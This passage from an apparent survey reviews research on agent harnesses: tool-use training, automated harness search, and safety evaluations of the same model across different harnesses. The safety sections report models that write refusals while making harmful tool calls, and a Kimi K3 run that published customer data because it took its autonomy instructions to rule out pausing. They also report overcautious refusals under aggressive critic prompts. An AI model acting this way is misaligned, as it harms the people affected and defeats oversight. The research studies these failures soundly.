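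*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for collected examples by training two copies of a model. One wrote a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the other tried to solve the task. The task-writer's reward for difficulty was highest when the solver succeeded in between a quarter and three quarters of its tries. Across five benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 24.9% to 47.8%, slightly above the 46.1% it reached with ToolRL's training data. Two 3-billion-parameter models gained only about 4.5 points each. These benchmarks also compare calls with a reference, so they don't measure how often the models would complete a whole task.

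### Renaming tools to suit the model

Many developers cannot retrain the model they use, but they can change its tools. Small models often invent a plausible tool name instead of using the one in the schema. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models were falling back on names they had seen in training. Their method, PA-Tool, renames each tool to something the model would choose.

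PA-Tool shows the model a description of the tool and asks for a name 32 times. It then scores each suggestion *s*<sub>i</sub> by how many of the others resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \#\{\, j \neq i : d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max} \,\}$$

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest suggestion. When ℓ<sub>max</sub> is 20, names within four changes of each other count as similar. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's name, and the harness keeps a list linking it to the original. PA-Tool renames arguments in the same way.

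The largest gain was 17 points, when Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.6% to 60.6% on a test of whether models notice that no suitable tool exists. Models also invented tool names 80% less often. Some scores fell, however. For example, Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 75.1% to 72.6% on requests that needed several tools.

The similarity score may not explain the improvement. Using the model's most frequent suggestion raised Llama-3.2-3B to 65.7% on the same test, better than PA-Tool. Names chosen by two software engineers raised it to 55.2%. So some of the improvement probably comes from clearer names that would help any model, and the rest from names that suit this model.

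### Automatic search for better harnesses

Other researchers let an agent rewrite the whole harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind PA-Tool) is one of the surveys' main examples. The model under test stays fixed while a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and full logs of earlier harnesses and writes a new one. The system tests the new harness on a set of tasks, saves the results and repeats. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses.

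The logs appear to be essential. In a text classification test, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the coding agent could read full logs, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries raised the median only to 34.9%, perhaps because a summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more structured process in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They began with GPT-5.4 in a deliberately bare harness whose only tool ran shell commands. In each round, the agent attempted every Terminal-Bench 2 task at least twice, and a second agent reported why attempts had failed. A third agent then edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that had not worked.

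Ten rounds of editing raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. The editing agent predicted improvements fairly well, as 33.7% of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted damage poorly, as only 11.8% of its warnings were correct, compared with 5.6% for random guesses.

Lin and colleagues also put each new part into the original harness by itself:

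| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only (code that runs between steps) | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| With all four | 77.0% |

The gains from adding the memory, tools and middleware separately totalled 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Several of the parts made the agent recheck its work before finishing, so together they wasted steps.

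Some groups want to automate more of the process. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a single eight-billion-parameter model both to edit its harness and to solve the tasks, and reports results comparable to Meta-Harness's on text classification. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models can improve a shared harness.

### Do the improvements carry over?

Both Terminal-Bench results have a serious weakness, because the researchers used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to measure its final score. A search can find changes that help only on those tasks. Lin and colleagues also reported the best harness from ten rounds, which favours a round that scored well by luck.

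On new tasks, their harness barely improved accuracy. It solved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified, two more issues out of 500 than the bare harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. It also raised the scores of models from other companies, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But that test reused the original 89 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a gain for new models on new tasks would be.

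The evidence for Meta-Harness is stronger in other fields. Its text classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that were not used in the search, compared with 70.2% for the best existing harness. In mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised scores on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used with the harness before. A standard retrieval method added 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from looking up examples at all.

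Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the Terminal-Bench claim more strictly in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). They ran a version of Lin and colleagues' method on 45 tasks, chose the best harness using 10 others, and tested it on another 34. On those 34 tasks, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after harness evolution. They ran fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and turned off a component that looks for ideas in outside sources. With only 34 test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points. Even so, most of the original 7.3-point gain probably doesn't carry over to new tasks.

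The computing power used to rewrite a harness could instead be used for repeated attempts at the same tasks. When the agents could see the benchmark's tests, five independent attempts solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, while five rounds of rewriting the harness solved 79.0%. The final rewritten harness solved 69.7% on a single attempt, only about 2 points more than the original. Most of the apparent benefit of rewriting the harness therefore came from having five attempts.

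A harness tuned for one model can also be a bad fit for another. Meta-Harness had found a Terminal-Bench harness for Claude Opus 4.6 that was near the top of the leaderboard for that model. When Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4 mini in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, it scored 36.0%. When they rewrote its strategy as plain instructions and gave them to the same model in Codex, the score was 57.3%. Codex differs from the original code in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the harness was a bad fit.

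### Do models work best in their makers' harnesses?

If companies train their models inside their own products, each model might do best in its maker's harness. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested this on ten long scenarios, such as building a game in stages. They compared their own harness with the development kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for building agents:

| Model | Researchers' harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
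|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit (written as 20.5% in the paper), and the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.2 reversed. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, which is too little to count as an advantage. The evidence that models generally do better in their own developer's kit therefore comes almost entirely from one model and ten scenarios. A single scenario going from complete failure to complete success would raise the average by 10 points.

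Two models from other companies also gained from Anthropic's kit. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have trained them for it, or that its prompts happen to suit them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other results suggest that models don't always perform better in their own developer's harness. METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. In the Terminal-Bench results that Lee, Nair and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in ForgeCode, the lowest and highest scores among the ten harnesses listed for it. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude Code, because several of the other teams had tuned their harnesses for this benchmark. Time limits may also have lowered its score, since Buchanan and colleagues found that most failed attempts in Claude Code ran out of time.

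Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, provide stronger evidence of fit between models and harnesses, although not of a home advantage. They tested agents on 98 research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
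| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The choice of harness changes which model scores higher, even though the two harnesses have almost identical averages, at 37.1 and 37.2. GLM beats Gemini by 25 points in Claude Code but loses to it by 5 in Codex. By the earlier variance formula, the harness component is close to zero, while the interaction component is slightly larger than the model component.

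The larger differences are probably not due to chance. GLM and Kimi did better in Claude Code in all three groups of subjects, and Gemini did better in Codex in all three. Gemini's very low score in Claude Code could still come from a single fixable fault. None of the four models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the Claude and GPT models ran only in their own makers' harnesses. The test therefore shows that fit can matter a great deal, but not that models work best in their makers' harnesses.

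### Will better models make harnesses unnecessary?

Some developers expect the harness to matter less as models improve. One argument is that simple harnesses already do nearly as well as elaborate ones. With GPT-5.4, Lin and colleagues' bare harness, which has a single shell tool, scored 69.7%. Codex scored 71.9%, a difference of about two tasks, and two other harnesses scored 62.9% and 47.2%. This is good evidence that a capable model can do most terminal tasks without specialised tools, and that a badly matched set of tools can be worse than almost none. But much of Codex's usual advantage on this benchmark comes from speed, which matters less with the hour per task that Lin and colleagues allowed. The results also don't show that a model can do without a harness, since even the bare one
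provides a shell tool.

The other argument is that training teaches models what the harness used to provide. ToolRL supports this for choosing tools and writing calls, since the 7B model gained 16 points without any change to its tools. Fan and colleagues found that models good at the command line no longer need separate file tools, which also supports the argument. However, PA-Tool often improved models that had already received supervised training in tool use, so the interface can still matter after training.

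Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more from a good harness because stronger ones can work out the same strategies for themselves. Their data support this only loosely. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the weakest of the three outside models and gained the least. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at its high reasoning setting but only 2.3 at both medium and extra-high. The harness's time and step limits came from runs at the high setting, so the results may reflect how well those limits suited each setting.

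People on the other side of the dispute point out that companies with the best models keep redesigning their harnesses. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at OpenAI built their own code checkers and monitoring tools for agents, while Anthropic built a system with separate agents for planning, writing and evaluating. These examples show that both companies considered the work worthwhile, but not how much the harnesses improved the results or whether the next models will need them. Seong and colleagues also have a stake in the dispute, because they work for a company that plans to sell automatic harness design.

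The evidence for this side is stronger on harder tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench may be a poor test of harness effects, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve. They therefore tested models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and let the agent change its own harness while it played. With the same number of moves, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both scores rose by about 80%, and the stronger model gained more points, so there was no sign that it needed the harness less.

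Each agent adapted to a single game, and nobody tested whether the result would help with another, so this doesn't show that one harness can work well for every task. But it does suggest why both sides can find support. The harness still had a large effect on the score, even though the agents did part of the engineering by writing their own tools, such as one that showed what had changed between two frames of the game. Better models may therefore reduce the work people put into harnesses well before they reduce the effect harnesses have on performance.

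## Safety tests of the same model in different settings

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it questions directly and grading its written replies. Companies then put the same model inside an application, with tools and instructions that were not part of the test. If an agent's behaviour depends on the combination of the model with these tools and instructions, a safety score for the model alone may not apply to the application.

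### Three reasons a safety score can change

Suppose a caller asks the airline's agent to cancel a stranger's reservation, and that the bare model nearly always refuses such requests.

The model's disposition to attempt something harmful may change in the application. For example, a system prompt that tells the agent to finish every request without stopping could lead the same model to call `cancel_reservation`. The opportunity to do harm may also change. A model without tools can only write about a cancellation, but with the tool, one bad decision takes away someone's seat unless the tool's code checks who owns the booking. Or only the measurement may change. A grader that searches for a phrase such as "I can't help with that" will miss refusals worded differently.

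The first two combine in a simple way:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The rate of harm depends on how often the model attempts a harmful action, which its disposition determines, and how often the attempt succeeds, which depends on the agent's tools, permissions and competence. Suppose a model attempts a harmful cancellation in 10% of test conversations and the tool always obeys, so 10% end in harm. A new harness adds a pushier prompt, which doubles the attempts to 20%, and an ownership check, which blocks nine out of ten attempts. Harm falls to 2%, so the application is safer even though the model attempts the harmful action more often. Measurement error can hide or exaggerate either change.

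### Direct questions against three harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, revised in October, compared the same models with and without a harness. The study used six leading models as they stood in February 2026 and four sets of questions:

- BBQ tests for social bias. Many of its 800 questions ask which of two people did something when the passage does not say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.
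- TruthfulQA has 817 factual questions that invite common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench supplied 500 requests, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and helps with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.
- The sycophancy test has 500 opinion questions in which the user's own views are clear. The model passes if it does not simply agree.

Every model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. The first was ReAct with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the question's text. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed each answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call and then combined the answers.

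Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan in advance but changed some details later. For example, Gringras replaced the original sycophancy questions because they turned out not to test sycophancy. The final analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

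The separate benchmarks show much larger changes, given here in percentage points compared with direct questions:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic looks harmless overall because its gains on two benchmarks nearly cancel its loss on BBQ. That loss came from questions whose passage gives the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up test that kept the number of calls the same and changed only the reviewing instructions suggests that the wording of the instructions caused the loss. Mild instructions moved each model's BBQ score by less than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). With the aggressive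 instructions, models said the answer was unknown on 31.6% of the answerable questions, up from 9.4%. The instructions made the models too cautious, which counts as a failure on BBQ just as bias does.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce did worst on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are both multiple-choice. A BBQ question might offer the options "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret". When the model split such a question, it usually left the options out of the sub-questions, so the calls that answered them did not include "Not answerable" as a choice. The final call included the original question and its options, but it also included the earlier answers, which the model had to turn into a choice.

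Gringras traced 150 questions through this process. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step (some questions had no options to begin with). They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first sub-question call, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras added them to every sub-question, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. Across the five models, map-reduce had reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and the change restored 103 of them. The note may have helped too, so the missing options probably explain at most about 60% of the loss on these two benchmarks.

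This test shows why a higher rate of biased answers may not mean more prejudice. DeepSeek's rate on BBQ's unanswerable questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% with map-reduce, but the data do not show how much of that rise came from the missing options.

A separate experiment measured the effect of question format without splitting anything. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

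| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the question format moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and reversed the ranking of two models on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, but they scored 60.0% and 75.0% on open-ended ones. However, a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the grading.

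Map-reduce more likely lowered scores by converting questions from multiple-choice to open-ended and back than by making them open-ended, since the open-ended format raised scores on the same two benchmarks. Extra calls alone did little harm. When three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, the multiple-choice total stayed at 772 out of 1,100, and the open-ended total fell only from 843 to 837.

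Similar faults turned up in Gringras's own software. In a side test of commercial and open-source agent frameworks, the code left out BBQ's answer options by mistake, and the models appeared never to admit uncertainty. In another case, the program that read the answers mistook the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for answer option I. This error created a 48-point gap between two frameworks on a factual test, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found both faults by reading the raw outputs; the statistical checks had missed the second one.

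### Opposite effects behind a small average

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%. Here are the results for each model, where a higher score means less sycophancy. (Gemini 3 Pro is missing because an older Gemini model had answered its questions.)

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
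| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus went from first place to third, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 16. A company that relied on the average would expect no change from map-reduce, but the results for Opus and Llama both changed substantially.

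The sub-questions may explain this difference. For about half of the questions, Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions. It then resisted agreeing only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. Llama repeated them for about a quarter of the questions, and its corresponding scores were 12.4% and 35.8%. Map-reduce may therefore have helped Llama by having it answer sub-questions without seeing the user's views, and hurt Opus by building those views into the intermediate answers. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, the harness changed the models' disposition, and the lost answer options only partly explain the results.

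In the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, the model 1.5% and the type of harness 0.5%. The pairing of model and harness explained another 0.5%, as much as the harness's average effect. The benchmark's share reflects large differences in difficulty (asked directly, models passed 90.8% of BBQ and 33.8% of the sycophancy test), which don't help a company choose a harness. All of these figures are shares of the variance in single answers, which makes every systematic effect look tiny, as in the capability tests. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score still varied by 47.5 points across the four settings, so the harness's small share does not mean that a developer can ignore it.

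### How reliable is an overall safety score?

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient, *G*, to judge whether combining the benchmarks into one safety score per model would mean much. *G* works like the inter-harness reliability described earlier, except that it treats the choice of benchmarks, as well as the choice of harnesses, as a source of error.

The estimate of *G* is 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance between the models' overall scores would reflect lasting differences. But the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the reliability could be anywhere from useless to very good. The calculation used only five models because Gemini lacked valid sycophancy results. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Models ranked differently on different benchmarks, and this was the biggest source of unreliability. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks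 and eight harnesses would raise *G* to about 0.51.

The project page for *Safety Under Scaffolding* still shows results from an earlier version of the study, giving *G* as 0.00 and stating that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". The October revision removed 2,696 faulty records, including the 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model. The revised results support only the weaker conclusion that nobody yet knows whether an overall score of this kind is reliable, which is still a good reason not to base a release decision on one.

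The study is also limited by its use of bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals as stand-ins for the harms that worry people most, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which it did not test. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also did much of the work of building the test software, so the prompts and scoring rules may suit it in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus reduces the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result does not depend on it. None of the harnesses gave a model anything to damage. ReAct had only three harmless tools, and most of its runs used none of them. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about measurement and some about the models' dispositions, but none about how they behave when they have the opportunity to cause damage.

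### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In AgentHarm (2024), Andriushchenko and colleagues gave models openly malicious tasks and simulated tools for carrying them out. Leading models complied surprisingly often. The benchmark also included harmless versions of the tasks to check whether a model was capable of doing them at all.

More recent studies compare what a model writes with what it does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in a chat but, when given tools, acted unsafely on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command-R-7B refused about as often in chat, so a chat test alone would have rated the two models about equally safe. With tools, however, it acted unsafely on requests it had refused only about a fifth as often as Qwen3-14B.

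A model can refuse and act at the same time. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that open-weight models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same contradiction in all six models it tested, and 219 cases remained even under prompts that stressed safety. A grader who reads only the text would mark all these cases as safe, a measurement error that cannot arise in a chat without tools.

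But measurement and opportunity explain only part of the difference between settings. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals appeared as soon as the model could see a tool, before anyone instructed it to act. The models still held a good deal of information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to a refusal less reliably. This is a change in disposition, because the researchers measured refusals rather than damage.

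Prompts can reverse part of the change, but how much varies widely between models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, instructions that stressed safety cut the rate of acting on refused requests from 25% to 3% for a Gemma model and from 37% to 11% for a Llama model, but left Qwen at 39%. Many of the models in these studies are small, and the largest current models may be more consistent.

### Household robots and the problem of incompetence

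Gringras cites a study of simulated household robots as evidence that an agent's design can affect safety more than the model does. The study, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine agent designs with GPT-4 and several other models on 750 tasks. Of these, 450 were hazardous, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. Except on long tasks, changing the design affected the results more than changing the model, which shifted them by less than 13 points.

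The details make this much weaker evidence about safety. With GPT-4, no design refused more than 10% of the hazardous tasks with specific instructions, and most refused none. CoELA carried out the fewest of these tasks, 16%, compared with 60% for Lota-Bench. But CoELA refused nothing. It did less harm because it was bad at completing tasks, and it also left 96% of the long tasks unfinished.

Yin and colleagues tried to separate caution from incompetence by comparing hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar length. If an agent completes 60% of the safe tasks it accepts but only 50% of the hazardous ones, they attribute the 10-point difference to deliberate failure. By this measure, every design refused or deliberately failed less than a quarter of the hazardous tasks, and ordinary planning failures were always more common. The design mostly changed how much harm an agent could do and hardly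 changed how cautious it was. The choice of model mattered little, partly because all the models showed about equally little caution.

Design made a more useful difference on long tasks with a safety condition, such as turning off a burner within two steps of turning it on. KARMA, a design with a special memory, completed 70% of these safely, compared with 4% for ReAct. A later study, *SafeMind* (2025), tested GPT-4o in five existing designs and a new one with safety modules. The new design's average safety rate was 24.5% higher than ReAct's, and it still succeeded at 93.8% of tasks, so it was not safer just because it failed more often.

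### Coding agents with matched harmless tasks

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with incompetence more directly. It pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. In one risky task, for example, a failing check blocks the merging of a code change, while in its twin the check passes. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. Programs then inspect files, databases and server logs to see whether the harm happened, so they can detect a leaked password even if the agent wrote that it refused the task.

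They ran 11 models in up to five harnesses, each with its own tools and prompts, for 51 pairings and 86,496 runs. These are the percentages of tasks on which some of the agents caused harm:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 46.9 | 44.7 |
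| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

The rates are high partly because one harmful run out of four is enough to count. An agent that had an independent 10% chance of doing harm in each run would score about 34%.

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both. It was much safer than Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent but much more dangerous in Codex. Claude Code was the safest harness for Opus 4.8 and the least safe for Qwen3.8-Max.

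For most models, however, the harness mattered far less. Seven models ran in all five harnesses. Applying the earlier variance formula to their harm rates gives a model component about 15 times as large as the interaction between model and harness, which is about four times as large as the harness component. Two thirds of the interaction comes from GLM-5.3. As with capability on Harness-Bench, a few bad pairings account for most of the effect, and a test in one harness could easily miss them.

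Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for the safety of stronger models, based on how often the same task ended in harm in one harness but not in another. The two weakest models caused harm on 81% to 98% of tasks in every harness, which leaves little room for outcomes to differ between harnesses. Among the stronger models, Kimi K3's harm rates varied by only 7 percentage points across harnesses, less than those of either weak model.

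In other agent benchmarks from 2026, safety also depended on the pairing of model and harness. In *AgentCanary* (2026), three harnesses had nearly equal average security scores across eight open-weight models (51.8, 50.4 and 52.3), but individual models' scores shifted by up to 15 points between harnesses, in different directions. *HarnessRisk* (2026) also found that models' safety rankings changed between harnesses. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one harness and 48.6% in another. *ClawSafety* presents this as confirming Gringras's result, but the cause must be different, because its test measures harmful actions and has no answer options that could be lost.

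Safety tests of the same model in different settings change prompts and tools together, so they rarely show whether a difference in behaviour comes from the model's disposition or from what the setting allows it to do. For example, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) attributes differences in one model's risks across harnesses to a combination of tool access, run length, stored state and controls during the run.

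Codex's system prompt instructs the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but it reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously, without asking for approval, ruled that out, and it published the change. In another Codex run with the same task and tools, it decided that those instructions did not override safety, and stopped. The difference lay in how the model interpreted its instructions. Similar reasoning may partly explain what went wrong with GLM-5.3 in Codex, but Kimi K3's own harm rate was only slightly higher in Codex than in the other harnesses.

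In another task, the damage depended on what an untrusted program could reach. Agents had to rename files with a program that secretly did other things. One agent became suspicious and tested the program on copies in a folder it called a sandbox, but the folder did not restrict the program's access, and the program left ten junk files in the real workspace. Qwen3.8-Max, running in Pi, was also suspicious but confined the program to a separate part of the file system, and the workspace stayed clean. A harness that confined untrusted programs automatically would have protected the first agent's workspace too.

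Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code without its permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, so that agents could work without a person present. Their harm rates therefore apply to agents with few restrictions. The same models might do much less damage in the same harnesses with the usual safeguards on.

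## What is seen in deployed products

Researchers running a benchmark fix the tasks, the harness and the limits, and usually leave out the user. People using a deployed product bring their own tasks, step in when something goes wrong and get frequent updates to the harness. These differences make it harder to separate the effects of the parts, but they also expose faults that benchmarks were not designed to detect. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and much of it from a single product, Claude Code.

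### Eleven coding agents compared by their source code

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, chosen to vary in design philosophy, maturity and market position. Four come from companies that also train models: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and Vibe from Mistral. The other seven are open-source projects. One of these, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other agents, and the researchers included it for contrast. They read versions current in July 2026, except for Claude Code, where the newest source they had was a copy from March. They did not run any of the agents, so the study describes how the harnesses work but does not measure their performance.

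The code of the agents studied can be sorted into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. The agents range from about 5,000 lines of code to over a million, but much of the extra code has little to do with solving tasks. For example, about three fifths of OpenCode's code is for its user interfaces and developer kits.

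None of the eleven runs its agent on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, and none searches code with embeddings, numerical representations that let software find passages with similar meanings. The coding agents rely mainly on keyword search, file names and instruction files that users keep in their projects. The developers also copy one another, so this agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they all discovered what works best. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for the points where users can insert their own checks, and Hermes, another open-source agent, matches edits in a way that its code comments attribute to OpenCode.

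The agents differ more in their permissions and in how they handle a full context:

| Agent | Checks on commands | When the context fills up |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Policy rules, users' own checks, a reviewing model and an operating-system sandbox | A model summarises the history at a set limit |
| Claude Code | Users' own checks, a classifier and a question to the user; sandbox optional | Summarises about 13,000 tokens before the limit and restores up to five files |
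| Gemini CLI | Asks the user in its default mode; sandbox available | Summarises at half the limit and keeps the latest 30% word for word |
| OpenCode | Allows most actions inside the project and asks about files outside it | Updates its previous summary and keeps the last two user turns |
| Pi | None; commands run with the user's own permissions | Summarises about 16,000 tokens before the limit and keeps the latest 20,000 |
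| mini-SWE-agent | Only limits on steps, cost and time | Keeps everything and never summarises |

With a context limit of 200,000 tokens, Gemini CLI's rule would replace most of the history with a summary at 100,000 tokens, while Pi's would do so at about 184,000. Halfway through a long task, the same model could therefore be working from a summary under Gemini CLI's rule but from the full history under Pi's.

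Permissions matter in a similar way. Suppose the model tries to delete a file outside the project. With default settings, Pi deletes it and OpenCode asks the user first. On Linux, Codex's sandbox makes everything outside the permitted folders read-only, so the deletion fails. Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

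A harness's instructions can also describe a check that its code doesn't perform. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. The airline's rule on basic economy tickets had the same weakness.

Some developers clearly believe that different models need different harnesses. OpenCode has nine base prompts for different model families, and it gives GPT models a different editing tool. Hermes sends instructions about using tools to GPT, Gemini and several other families but never to Claude, and its code comments mention failures that the developers had seen in particular models. Because these developers work with models and harnesses every day, their choices are evidence that the effect of a harness depends on the model, but the code does not show how much the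 adjustments help.

The harnesses also change quickly. Barbaste and colleagues studied eight of the agents in April and had to revise three of their main observations three months later. In April, for example, most of the prompts that mentioned Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, told the agent not to save changes to the project's history unless the user asked. By July, Mistral had replaced this rule in Vibe with instructions on how to save changes. OpenAI delivers Codex's prompts from its own servers, so it can change them without the user installing anything.

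### When the product changed and the model did not

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

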